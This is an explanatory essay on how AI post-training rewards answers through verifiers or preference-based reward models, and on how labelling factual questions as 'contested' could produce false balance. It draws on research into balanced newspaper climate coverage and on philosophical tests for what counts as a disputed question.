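# False balance and political pressure when AI training labels factual questions as contested

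## How AI training separates facts from preferences

False balance means presenting two positions as if the evidence supported them more equally than it does. Critics of journalism use the term for news reports that give similar space to a well-supported finding and a fringe objection. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce false balance, and the way developers train them affects how often this happens.

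A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In a second phase, called post-training, the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can get the score by checking an answer against evidence or by asking people which of several answers they prefer. The choice matters a great deal for factual questions that divide the public.

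"Is the climate warming because of human activity?" is a factual question, and the evidence from measurements and physics is strong enough for a plain yes. "Should carbon be taxed?" is a value question. Facts matter to it too, such as how far a tax would cut emissions and who would end up paying, but two people who agreed on all of those facts could still disagree about the tax because they weigh growth, fairness and future harm differently. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) notes that philosophers dispute whether value claims can be true or false at all. Training depends on a more practical difference, which is that a developer can use evidence alone to defend an answer to the first question but not to the second.

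### Checking an answer

A verifier is a procedure that scores an answer against evidence or a reference answer. The simplest verifiers are short programs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, lists typical checks for whether a maths answer matches the reference answer, software passes its tests, or a given fact is present. NVIDIA describes one such check in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of its open models. The model writes a C++ program for a competition problem, and the training system compiles it and runs it against the problem's tests. The program earns 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise.

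Other verifiers are less mechanical. NVIDIA used a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to score maths and science answers while training one of its models. A judge like this could score answers to the climate question. The reference answer would state that human activity is the main cause, and the judge would give a 1 to any answer that agreed. Someone still has to write the reference answer, and if it were wrong, the judge would reward answers that repeated the error.

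Verifiers also reject some correct answers. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer of "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". A crude verifier might likewise reject "yes, almost entirely, with a small natural contribution" because the reference is "yes". But rule-based verifiers take little compute, give the same answer the same score every time, and let the developer state exactly what earns the reward. *What Broke & Why* therefore advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever possible, though it concedes that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness.

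### Learning from comparisons

Where no check exists, developers use preference judgments, which are ratings or comparisons that record which answer a person likes or approves of. Typically a rater reads a prompt and two answers and says which is better. The datasets are large; the one Wang and colleagues used has 40,821 samples, each with two answers and up to three written comments on each answer, from more than 7,000 annotators.

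A vote for an answer does not record why the voter chose it. Wang and colleagues note that the top-voted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on StackExchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A rater who picks an answer about the climate may be rewarding its accuracy, tone, length or agreement with the rater's own opinion.

People cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers build a reward model, a model trained to predict human judgments and used to score another model's answers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each answer gets a score, $r_A$ or $r_B$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A is

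$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1.

Suppose 20 raters compare two answers to the climate question. Answer A says that human activity is the main cause of the warming, answer B says that experts are divided, and 17 raters choose A. Fitting the scores means finding the probability of choosing A that makes these votes most likely. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, works through the same numbers with a coin that lands heads 17 times out of 20, and the best estimate is 17/20, or 0.85. A has that probability if its score is 1.73 points higher than B's, since $1/(1+e^{-1.73}) \approx 0.85$. Scores of 1.73 and 0 fit the votes as well as scores of 11.73 and 10, because only the difference enters the formula. This is why Wang and colleagues caution that a score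 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Twenty votes give only a rough estimate of the lead. Hanada observes that probabilities between about 0.7 and 0.95 all remain fairly plausible for the coin. On the score scale, that range corresponds to leads from 0.85 to 2.94. If only 8 of the 20 raters had chosen A, the fitted lead would be −0.41 and answer B would get the higher score, even though the evidence about the climate would be the same.

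In practice, developers train a single neural network, the reward model, rather than fitting a separate pair of scores for each comparison. The model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. It can then score answers that no rater saw, and its score for an answer about the climate may depend largely on choices raters made about quite different prompts.

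Wang and colleagues propose a way to recover some of the lost reasons. They used a language model to turn annotators' written comments into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable, and kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same answer had raised a similar one. This cut about 1.2 million principles to roughly 100,000. A reward model trained on the result can score accuracy separately from charm. But the accuracy scores still depend on what the annotators believed, so the method would repeat their mistake on a question that many of them get wrong.

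### From a score to a changed model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and NVIDIA both use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, according to NVIDIA's report and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model writes several answers to one prompt (16 in NVIDIA's runs), the training system scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group average. If 4 of the 16 answers pass a verifier and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above average and each failing answer is 0.25 below. The usual version also divides these differences by the spread of the scores. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word choices in the better answers slightly more probable and those in the worse answers slightly less probable. When all 16 answers earn the same score, the differences are zero and the prompt has no effect.

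The arithmetic is the same when a reward model supplies the scores. If it gives plain answers to the climate question 0.9 on average and both-sides answers 1.4, the plain answers fall below the group average and become rarer, however strong the evidence for them. This step doesn't compare answers with the evidence, so the important decision is the developer's earlier choice of which kind of score a question will get.

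### How developers route questions today

Published training reports show developers making that choice by type of task. Apple lists its categories in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025):

| Type of prompt | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Text only, in any language | Reward model |
| Image with text | Reward model |
| Mathematics | Rule-based check of the answer |
| Science and mathematics reasoning with an image | Rule-based check of the answer |

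DeepSeek separates tasks by how easy they are to verify. It checks the easy ones with rules or test cases. For the rest, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a generative reward model, which reasons in words about an answer using a written scoring guide and needs far fewer human annotations than the usual kind of reward model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA first ran training with verifiers and training on human feedback as separate stages, with verifiers early and human feedback last. In the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA ran them together, sending each sample "to the corresponding verifier or reward model for scoring".

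NVIDIA then routed prompts a second time for the larger of the two models. It trained several specialist models, then trained a single student model to imitate whichever specialist was responsible for each kind of prompt. One specialist was a reasoning model that had learned from 25,600 examples with verified answers, nine-tenths of which were science problems. Another was an "alignment teacher" that had learned mainly from human feedback. In the first stage of imitation, the reasoning model handled 25% of the prompts and the alignment teacher handled 20%.

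The climate question could be sorted either way. If it were written as an ordinary sentence, it would count as a text-only prompt under Apple's scheme and go to the reward model, along with the question about the carbon tax. If it were written as a science problem with a reference answer, it could go to NVIDIA's verifier and reasoning specialist. This is an inference from the published categories, since the companies' descriptions of routing don't mention climate questions, but it suggests that the reward can depend on evidence or on approval according to how a question is formatted.

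Developers have a practical reason to use a reward model for prose. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared different rewards on the same prompts, using maths problems, general questions from the web and chat requests. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges open-ended answers, the model trained on web questions scored 35.1 with a verifier and 47.8 with a reward model. A model trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 61.2. That model also nearly matched the verifier-trained one on maths and code, so preference scoring need not reduce accuracy in those fields. It is much less clear whether this carries over to the climate question, where raters may have political reasons to prefer a wrong answer that they don't have in maths.

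Apple found that its human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference comparisons it sampled, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. In response, it selected prompts whose preference labels closely matched predicted helpfulness ratings, and reported gains on several benchmarks. This method favours prompts with consistent ratings, but it does not show whether the remaining disagreements arose because the question was a matter of taste, the graders found it hard or the evidence leaves it open.

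### The contested label as a third route

A contested label would do part of that sorting explicitly. It marks a training question as one where no single answer should be rewarded as correct. The question would then go to preference judgment even if a developer could write a reference answer for it. Ordinary chat prompts go to a reward model because nobody has a way to check them, but the label would send the climate question there because people dispute the answer, even though there is already a working way to check it.

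No developer appears to have documented a "contested" label for factual questions. Apple's categories do not include one, and neither do DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's accounts of how they assign rewards. Companies publish only part of what they do, so some may use one internally, but based on the published evidence, the label is a proposal.

Some existing practices come close to separating factual questions from matters of preference. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write 2,000 questions about politically or culturally contested issues in the United States. Each question has labels for its topic, its broader issue family and whether its wording leans left, right or neither, but no label for the state of the evidence. DeepSeek's chatbot software can classify how much a user's question calls for authoritative sources, which shows that labelling individual questions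 is technically easy. However, it does this when a user asks a question, and the result is not described as a training reward.

Developers also publish documents about how their models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to default to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training. Such guidance can influence which answers earn a reward. Even with a general commitment to objectivity, someone must still decide whether a particular question is settled.

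A yes-or-no label for whether a question is contested can't show how strong the evidence is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a system that treats a contested statement in its data as something someone said and estimates the probability that it is true. Such a system could assign a very high probability to a statement about the cause of recent warming and a much lower one to a specific forecast of its future pace. This design is still a proposal, and developers who use yes-or-no labels have to decide how strong the evidence must be for a question to count as factual.

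A settled question, for this purpose, is a factual question on which the evidence is strong enough that one answer should be stated as correct. The tests for "strong enough" are themselves disputed. Whatever test a developer adopts, the label can be right or wrong in two ways each:

| State of the evidence | Labelled settled | Labelled contested |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Correct: the supported answer earns the reward | False balance: the supported answer loses its reward for being correct |
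| Open | False settlement: one answer earns the reward without enough evidence | Correct: no single answer earns a reward as the right one |

The climate question belongs in the top row. If a developer labels it contested, training no longer rewards an answer for correctly naming human activity as the cause. The reward depends instead on whether raters prefer that answer to one that says experts are divided. The wrong label makes false balance possible but not inevitable, since raters may still prefer the accurate answer, in which case the trained model will keep giving it.

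An example for the bottom row is the question of how much the planet will eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. This is also a factual question, but climate scientists answer it with a range. If a developer labelled it settled and entered a single figure as the reference, the verifier would give false precision a score of 1 and an honest range a score of 0. A verifier that works perfectly can therefore produce false settlement, which means treating a question as settled when the evidence leaves it open.

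The carbon tax falls outside the table, which covers only factual questions. Real prompts are often harder to classify. Most of the 2,000 questions in *From Constitutions to Control* were meant to follow the form "What do you think about X?" A user who asks this about climate change may want to know the cause of the warming, the model's opinion on policy, or both. A single label for the whole prompt would either remove the reward for getting the cause right or impose a reference answer on the policy question.

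## What balanced news coverage did to settled questions

News editors have long had to decide whether to report a factual claim as true or as one side of a dispute. An editor who presents a settled question as a dispute makes much the same mistake as a developer who labels it contested. Researchers have counted how often newspapers did this with climate change and have run experiments on how it affects readers.

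### Why reporters balance their sources

Journalistic balance means quoting legitimate spokespeople from both sides of a dispute and giving them roughly equal attention. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, traces the practice to the first half of the twentieth century, when British and American journalism was becoming a profession and journalists wanted to show that they could report without taking sides. Balance suits a value question such as whether to tax carbon, where readers need to hear the best case for each answer, but it becomes false balance when reporters apply it to the cause of global warming.

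Journalists have understandable reasons for quoting both sides. Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) explain in *Beyond false balance* that it helps them demonstrate their objectivity and fend off accusations of one-sided coverage. It also saves work. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, cite an earlier description of balance as "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter on a deadline may have neither the time nor the training to find out which of two scientists is right, but can still quote both accurately. Conflict also attracts an audience. Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) found that American newspaper and television journalists' preference for personalities, drama and novelty reinforced the habit of quoting both sides.

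Reporters sometimes give balanced coverage to theories they know are not credible science. Brüggemann and Engesser describe a 1995 study in which the communication researcher James Dearing examined newspaper stories about scientists with fringe theories, including one about the cause of AIDS. The reporters told Dearing they knew these scientists did not represent credible science, but their neutral articles still gave the theories credibility.

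Readers have little way of spotting false balance. Terzian compares them to someone who inherits an unsigned painting and asks two art historians whether a famous artist painted it. If one says yes, the other says no, and neither seems more reliable, the owner should stay undecided. A newspaper reader who sees two scientists disagree can sensibly reason the same way, but doesn't know that the reporter took one from a large majority and the other from a small minority. Terzian concludes that it is fair to blame the news organisation for the resulting error, since editors can predict it.

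### How newspapers covered the cause of global warming

For their 2004 paper, Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They left out letters and opinion pieces, found 3,543 stories and drew a sample of 636. For the 340 that dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming, they recorded how each story handled the question:

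| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of the 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Only the view that it exists | 5.88% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on the view that it exists | 35.29% |
| Both sides, with roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |

Boykoff and Boykoff considered the largest group, 179 stories, biased by balance. They thought the 35.29% that quoted both sides but emphasised the human contribution came closest to the scientific view. So they objected to the weight reporters gave sceptics, not to every story that quoted one.

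Most news stories about climate change from 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution. Balance became the norm in 1990, after a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had become prominent and American politicians had begun calling for more research. Organised campaigns also exploited reporters' habit of seeking a second side. Coverage became more evenly divided even as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was becoming more confident that humans were affecting the climate.

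The standard of comparison is weaker for the early years because the IPCC statement that Boykoff and Boykoff quote, about a "discernible" human effect on the climate, dates from a 1996 report. A balanced story from 1990 may have been closer to the evidence of its day than the same story would have been in 2002, but both count the same in a single total for the whole period.

Boykoff and Boykoff also counted how newspapers covered what to do about warming. Of 367 relevant stories, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory and from cautious to urgent. They called this biased too, because many scientists had urged immediate and mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had a false balance problem but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do. The objection is good because the choice between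 voluntary and mandatory cuts is partly a value question. The 52.65% figure is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78.20% figure.

Another objection is that balanced coverage may not have misled the public. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites surveys in which Americans strongly accepted the scientific consensus despite years of such coverage. A count of articles can't settle this, because it measures only what newspapers printed, not what readers took from it.

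### How the coverage changed

Balanced coverage later became much rarer. According to Brüggemann and Engesser, a repeat of the American count found that the balanced share fell from more than a third of articles in 2003 to about 3% in 2006. They examined 936 articles from 2011 and 2012, from 25 news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They checked each article against four basic statements, including that the planet is warming and that humans are largely responsible, and found that only 2–4% of articles challenged any one statement.

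Journalists still mentioned or quoted people who rejected those statements in almost a fifth of the articles, but in more than 69% of those cases they also criticised them, for example by pointing out their lack of expertise in climate science. Brüggemann and Engesser call this "dismissive quotation". They also surveyed the journalists and found that those who wanted to keep such people out of the news quoted them at least as often as those who wanted to give them an equal voice. Counting quotations alone would have made much of this criticism look like balance.

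*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) covered a longer period, from 2005 to 2019. It sampled 4,856 articles at random from 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries, and 2,662 of them took a position on the causes of climate change. Of these, 2,397 (90%) presented humans as the main cause, 150 (6%) gave false balance and 113 (4%) denied or played down the human role. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, soon after bloggers published emails stolen from climate researchers, and highest in 2015, at 96%.

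The fall from 53% to 6% is only a rough comparison, because McAllister and colleagues studied more countries and included letters and opinion pieces, whose writers have less reason to present both sides. But the New York Times and the Washington Post appear in both studies, and their rates of false balance in the later one were only 6.9% and 3.9%. McAllister and colleagues note that researchers were still citing the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem, and they recommend that researchers stop making that claim.

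The remaining coverage that disputed climate science was mostly concentrated in a few places. In Canada's National Post, 20% of relevant articles denied or played down the human role in climate change, while 9% balanced it against opposing views. Brüggemann and Engesser found 77 British articles that challenged the basic science, and one Daily Telegraph columnist wrote 48% of them. These writers were arguing for one side, so a rule against false balance would not have stopped them.

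Coverage outside newspapers is less reassuring. Cosmos' *New and old media give climate contrarians visibility* reports on an analysis of about 100,000 articles and blogs, in which people who reject the consensus appeared in 49% more items than scientists who support it. In 30 mainstream outlets the difference was only 1%. Even there, the two groups had nearly equal visibility despite very unequal evidence, although an appearance is not always an endorsement, as the dismissive quotations show. On television, denial of the science has been giving way to other arguments against acting on it, according to Nieman Lab's *On TV, skepticism about the science of climate change is dying out*.

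### What balanced stories do to readers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a story from everything else a reader has heard. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested coverage of the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read articles that presented claims both for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced articles were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

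Balanced articles usually leave readers to guess how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told every participant exactly how many experts held each view. Some participants also read one comment from each side. If they used the count properly, the comments would not change their estimate of how far the experts agreed.

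In one experiment, Koehler showed each participant the results of a poll of leading American economists on one of four statements, two with strong agreement and two without. In the poll, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions at lower cost than fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Only 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, while 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed. Participants then answered three questions about how far the experts agreed, including the chance that two experts picked at random would share an opinion. The percentages gave them enough information to work out that chance, which was about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage.

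Among the 393 people Koehler analysed, those who read a comment from each side still saw less agreement among economists on the two high-consensus statements, while their answers on the other two barely changed. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. The effects were small. The greater drop in perceived agreement on the high-consensus statements than on the other two accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers once other factors in the analysis are set aside (partial eta squared = 0.028).

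Koehler found the same pattern with films. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a good, mixed or bad review, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Those who also read an excerpt from the best and the worst review distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. In three versions of the experiment, the gap between the groups was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. It was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. The difference in points was modest. In the first version, the average estimate for a good film was 88.4 among those who read the excerpts and 90.0 among those who didn't.

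Koehler chose unnamed films and technical economic questions partly so that participants would not already have strong opinions. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of the format, but they don't show how it works on a political subject. *When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. People who read the views of someone who rejected the consensus thought there was less agreement among experts, even when a statement of the consensus view accompanied the dissent, and whether or not the dissenter was an expert.

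Results vary between experiments. Koehler describes one from 2004 in which a comment from a disagreeing expert did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers, and another from 2012 in which opposing articles raised uncertainty about one issue and lowered it about another. The evidence supports a real but often small effect on what readers think experts believe. There is weaker evidence that this effect then changes readers' own beliefs.

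### Telling readers where the evidence lies

The best-known remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting. The reporter finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tells the audience, while still quoting people who disagree. A climate story might quote a sceptic and add that about 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe two ways to apply the idea to public discussions. Organisers can invite more defenders of the consensus than deniers, or warn the audience about false balance beforehand.

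In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, reminding participants of the broad expert consensus reduced the weight they gave to people who denied climate change, according to Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) likewise concludes that showing how much expert support each competing claim has can reduce some of the uncertainty that conflicting coverage creates.

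Koehler's results and Imundo and Rapp's can both be true if a consensus statement undoes only part of the harm from false balance. Imundo and Rapp tested whether the statement helped people who had read a dissenting view. Koehler gave everyone the full expert count and found that opposing comments still misled them. Whether the count came before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement, so moving the statement to the top of a story may not remove the remaining effect. A more vivid presentation might do more. Koehler cites an experiment in which figures about expert opinion on vaccines did more to offset the effect of false balance on readers' own beliefs when a photograph of scientists accompanied them.

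Rode et al. (2021) describe good experimental evidence that consensus messages raise people's estimates of scientific agreement, but mixed results on whether these messages increase belief in global warming or support for action.

### The BBC changes its rule

The BBC tried to shift its science coverage from giving each side equal attention to reflecting the weight of evidence. In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the corporation, published a review of the impartiality and accuracy of that coverage. As Koehler recounts, the review suggested that some of it had shown false balance, and the BBC later offered reporters workshops on the problem. In a 2014 follow-up, the Trust stressed that programmes should try to find out which view most scientists support and tell viewers and listeners plainly.

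The BBC's editorial guidelines, which Terzian quotes, call for "due impartiality" and for "due weight" to the main strands of an argument. The word "due" allows an editor to give a poorly supported view less room than a well-supported one, but the editor must judge how much less.

The BBC's climate news in 2011 and 2012 was already in line with the new approach. Brüggemann and Engesser found that it did not challenge the basic science and rarely quoted people who did. Their sample doesn't show whether the review caused this.

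Discussion programmes were harder to change. In 2018, four years after the Trust's follow-up, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on "Is climate change real?" between Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, and Philip Foster, who denied it. Read refused to take part and criticised the BBC in the Guardian, but the station found another guest and went ahead. More recently, according to Nieman Lab, a panellist on *Question Time*, the BBC's political debate programme, called the IPCC's climate models "complete nonsense". Producers build such programmes around disagreement, so the format may make the rule harder to follow.

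Terzian also describes how the BBC covered the Conservative Party's claim, during the 2019 election campaign, that it was building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's online fact-checkers found that it was not. The main evening television news reported Boris Johnson's claim and a rebuttal from Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, but left out the fact-checkers' verdict. The researchers who compared the coverage suspected that editors were afraid of appearing partial in such a prominent bulletin. If so, better information would not have been enough to fix the coverage, because the pressure to balance came from the fear of political complaints.

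In 2022 the BBC's director of editorial policy said that everyone, even people who believe the Earth is flat, should expect the broadcaster to represent their views appropriately. Terzian treats this as an extreme example of false balance. But "appropriately" could also mean a brief mention with a clear correction, which would be consistent with the 2014 advice, so programmes could differ widely depending on who applies the rule.

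### When the dissenter might be right

Editors who leave out dissent can also be wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accused Boykoff and Boykoff of making "a case for censorship in favor of special interests". The institute had its own interest, since Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 paper lists it among the lobby groups that shaped American climate policy. The accusation also doesn't fit what the paper measured, because Boykoff and Boykoff considered stories that quoted both sides with the right emphasis the most accurate.

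But the worry doesn't depend on who raises it. An editor may mistake a popular view for a proven one, or treat agreement on a basic point as agreement on details that scientists still dispute. *Boykoff revisited* distinguishes the aspects of climate science on which agreement is strong from those still under real debate. A newspaper that dropped every critic of a particular forecast on the grounds that humans are warming the planet would wrongly present that forecast as settled.

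Equal space was accurate in Koehler's minimum-wage example because 38% of economists agreed and 36% disagreed. A story that quoted only one side would have misled readers, while one comment from each side did little to distort their sense of the disagreement. Weight-of-evidence reporting works for both evenly divided and settled questions because it includes the dissenter and reports how much support the dissent has. Its weakness is that someone must first estimate that support, and an editor who gets it wrong will pass the error on with added authority.

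### From one story to many answers

None of these researchers studied how developers train language models, so the comparison is an inference. Developers seem likely to have similar motives to reporters. A developer who fears accusations of political bias, or who has nobody qualified to write a reference answer, could label a claim contested instead of checking it, just as a reporter can present both sides instead of checking. The effect on readers is probably similar too. Someone who asks a chatbot about the climate and reads one argument from each side has no more reason than a newspaper reader to suspect that one side has much more support. Koehler's results suggest that a sentence about the consensus would help but might not fully correct the impression.

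A newspaper editor who balances a story puts both views on the page, but labeling a question as contested in AI training leaves the outcome to human raters, who may still prefer the correct answer. The research on newspapers can't show whether raters do.

A training label can also have wider effects than an editor's decision. An editor chooses balance story by story, and a rival newspaper's editor can choose differently on the same day. In 2012, British readers could find the basic science denied in the Daily Telegraph and defended in the Guardian. A training label can shape many answers because training changes the parameters the model uses in every later conversation. If the model learns from several labelled questions that both-sides answers earn high scores, it may also give such answers to questions nobody labelled.

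Central control makes some corrections easier. American newspapers abandoned balanced climate coverage only as many reporters and editors changed their practice, whereas a developer could correct a label and retrain the model, improving its answers for all users. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a training label is normally visible only inside the company, while anyone can read a newspaper and see whom it quoted. Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers for false balance, but they can't tell from the answers alone whether a label, the raters or something else in training produced it.

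## Who decides that a factual question is disputed

A developer who uses a contested label has to decide which questions should get it. Teachers make a similar choice when they present a claim as true or leave it open for pupils to debate, and philosophers of education have argued for decades about how teachers should choose. Their proposals and the common practice of relying on experts provide four tests for whether a question is disputed. The tests give different results for the cause of global warming.

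### Four tests

The behavioural test counts a question as disputed if many people disagree about it. A developer can apply it with an opinion poll, without having to judge the evidence. The British philosopher of education R. F. Dearden objected in 1981 that under this test even the shape of the earth would become controversial once enough people insisted that it was flat, however bad their reasons. A defender can reply that the developer can't bend a poll's result to fit its own opinions, and that a high threshold, such as a third of the public, would keep out fringe beliefs. Such a threshold would exclude the flat earth, but it does not help much with climate change, where the dissenting minority is large in some countries.

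Dearden preferred an epistemic test, under which a question is disputed if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Michael Hand, another philosopher of education, defended this test for schools in 2008, starting from the idea that teachers should help pupils base their beliefs on evidence and argument. A teacher can fail to do this through false balance, by presenting a settled claim as open and making the evidence look weaker than it is, or through false settlement, by presenting an open claim as settled and getting pupils to believe it without enough grounds.

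It is hard to decide what counts as contrary to reason. As Terzian's comparison with the unsigned painting suggests, a newspaper reader who has seen one scientist on each side can reasonably remain undecided about the climate. The test therefore works better if it refers to all publicly available evidence, not to what one person has read. Someone still has to weigh that evidence, and a developer's staff could mistake a view that is common in their own circle for the only reasonable one. A developer can best answer this worry by publishing its reasons for a judgement about evidence and letting outsiders look for mistakes in them.

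The political test counts a question as disputed if the disagreement depends on public values, such as fairness or liberty, rather than facts. It fits the carbon tax well. But if a developer used it alone, no factual question would count as disputed, even those that scientists have not answered. People also mix facts and values in the same argument, so it can be hard to tell which a disagreement depends on. A defender of the test can accept both points and use it only as a first step, to separate out the value questions before applying a different test to the rest.

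The expert consensus test counts a question as disputed if the relevant experts disagree. One way to measure disagreement is to poll them, as in the poll of economists that Koehler used in his experiments. One objection to the test is that experts can agree and still be wrong. Another is that someone has to choose the experts and decide how much agreement is enough. A developer could make a settled question look divided by polling everyone with a science degree instead of the people who study the subject. But a developer that doesn't rely on experts will usually have to rely on raters or its own staff, who know less. Other people can also repeat a poll of a clearly defined group.

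Experts may agree on a claim before there is strong evidence for it, or some may keep rejecting a claim long after the evidence for it has become overwhelming. The epistemic test would go by the evidence in both cases, but applying it takes more work than counting experts.

### The same six questions under each test

The table below applies the tests to six questions. "Yes" means the question counts as disputed under that test. The entries are judgements about current opinion and evidence, and some could change.

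| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political | Expert consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans the main cause of recent global warming? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes, if a sizeable minority is enough | No | No | No |
| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do higher minimum wages reduce employment? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did COVID-19 come from an animal or a laboratory? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, though many virologists favour an animal source |
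| Should carbon be taxed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Experts can estimate the effects but can't settle the choice |

The top three questions, including the one about warming, have clear answers. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. State officials certified Joe Biden's victory in 2020, and the lawsuits that tried to overturn it failed. Officials and courts are the authorities on election results, as scientists are on the climate, because no profession has the job of polling its members about who won.

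The evidence on minimum wages is less clear, and the economists in the poll Koehler used split almost evenly. Economists who disagree about a small increase might agree that a tenfold increase would destroy jobs, so a developer would need to label specific questions rather than the whole topic. On the origin of COVID-19, researchers have found neither an infected animal that could have been the source nor direct evidence of a laboratory accident, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions.

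A developer who used the behavioural test with a low threshold would label all six questions contested and stop rewarding correct answers to the three settled ones. A developer who used only the political test would label the carbon tax question contested but not the question of where COVID-19 came from, which would then need a reference answer. The developer could write that the origin is unknown, but that would mean applying the epistemic test as well.

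The epistemic and expert consensus tests give the same result on all five factual questions. This suggests that, at least for well-known disputes, a developer's choice between these two tests matters less than whether the developer treats public disagreement alone as enough to make a question contested.

### Rules that researchers write

Researchers need some test for choosing a set of controversial questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for 20 issues on which American opinion is strongly divided. For each issue, they searched past surveys for one common question that captured the main disagreement, such as whether abortion should be legal. They deliberately chose questions about policy and values. They give the example of asking whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether climate change is occurring.

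This rule combines the political and behavioural tests by requiring both a conflict of values and a divided public. It would exclude all five factual questions in the table from PARETO, Stray and colleagues' dataset of how people on each side of an issue rate AI answers. But it may not exclude every factual dispute, because they took the prompts for the AI models from Reddit and preserved the users' emotional and political language. An angry post about immigration or policing may contain a false claim that an accurate answer might have to correct.

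*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for a system that summarises documents about debatable questions, such as "Is law school worth it?" It defines a question as debatable if the documents give opposing and equally valid "yes" and "no" answers. The definition includes "equally valid" to exclude questions like "Is the earth flat?", where a balanced summary could spread misinformation.

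The definition is epistemic, but the condition Balepur and colleagues enforce is closer to the behavioural test, since it requires only that both answers be common in the documents. In their two collections of documents, the larger side had 65% and 62% of the documents on average. One collection came from Debatepedia, a website where users collect sources for and against a position, and they rely partly on that community's judgement for the quality of the questions.

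The gap between definition and practice matters because Balepur and colleagues score summaries for balance. Their fairness measure, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the documents a summary cites with an even split. If $p$ is the share of cited documents that answer "yes", then with natural logarithms the score is

$$D = p \ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)$$

A summary with a lower score counts as fairer. One that cites both sides equally scores 0, one with 65% of its citations supporting one side scores about 0.05, and one with 97% scores about 0.56. A summary that reflected the 97% agreement among climate scientists would therefore look very unfair by this measure.

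Balepur and colleagues also compare a summary's citations with the actual split among its source documents. That measure allows a summary to be uneven, but the summary will reflect the evidence only if the documents do. The researchers consider the comparison with an even split more important for balance, which is sensible for questions about law school but would be a mistake for questions about the climate.

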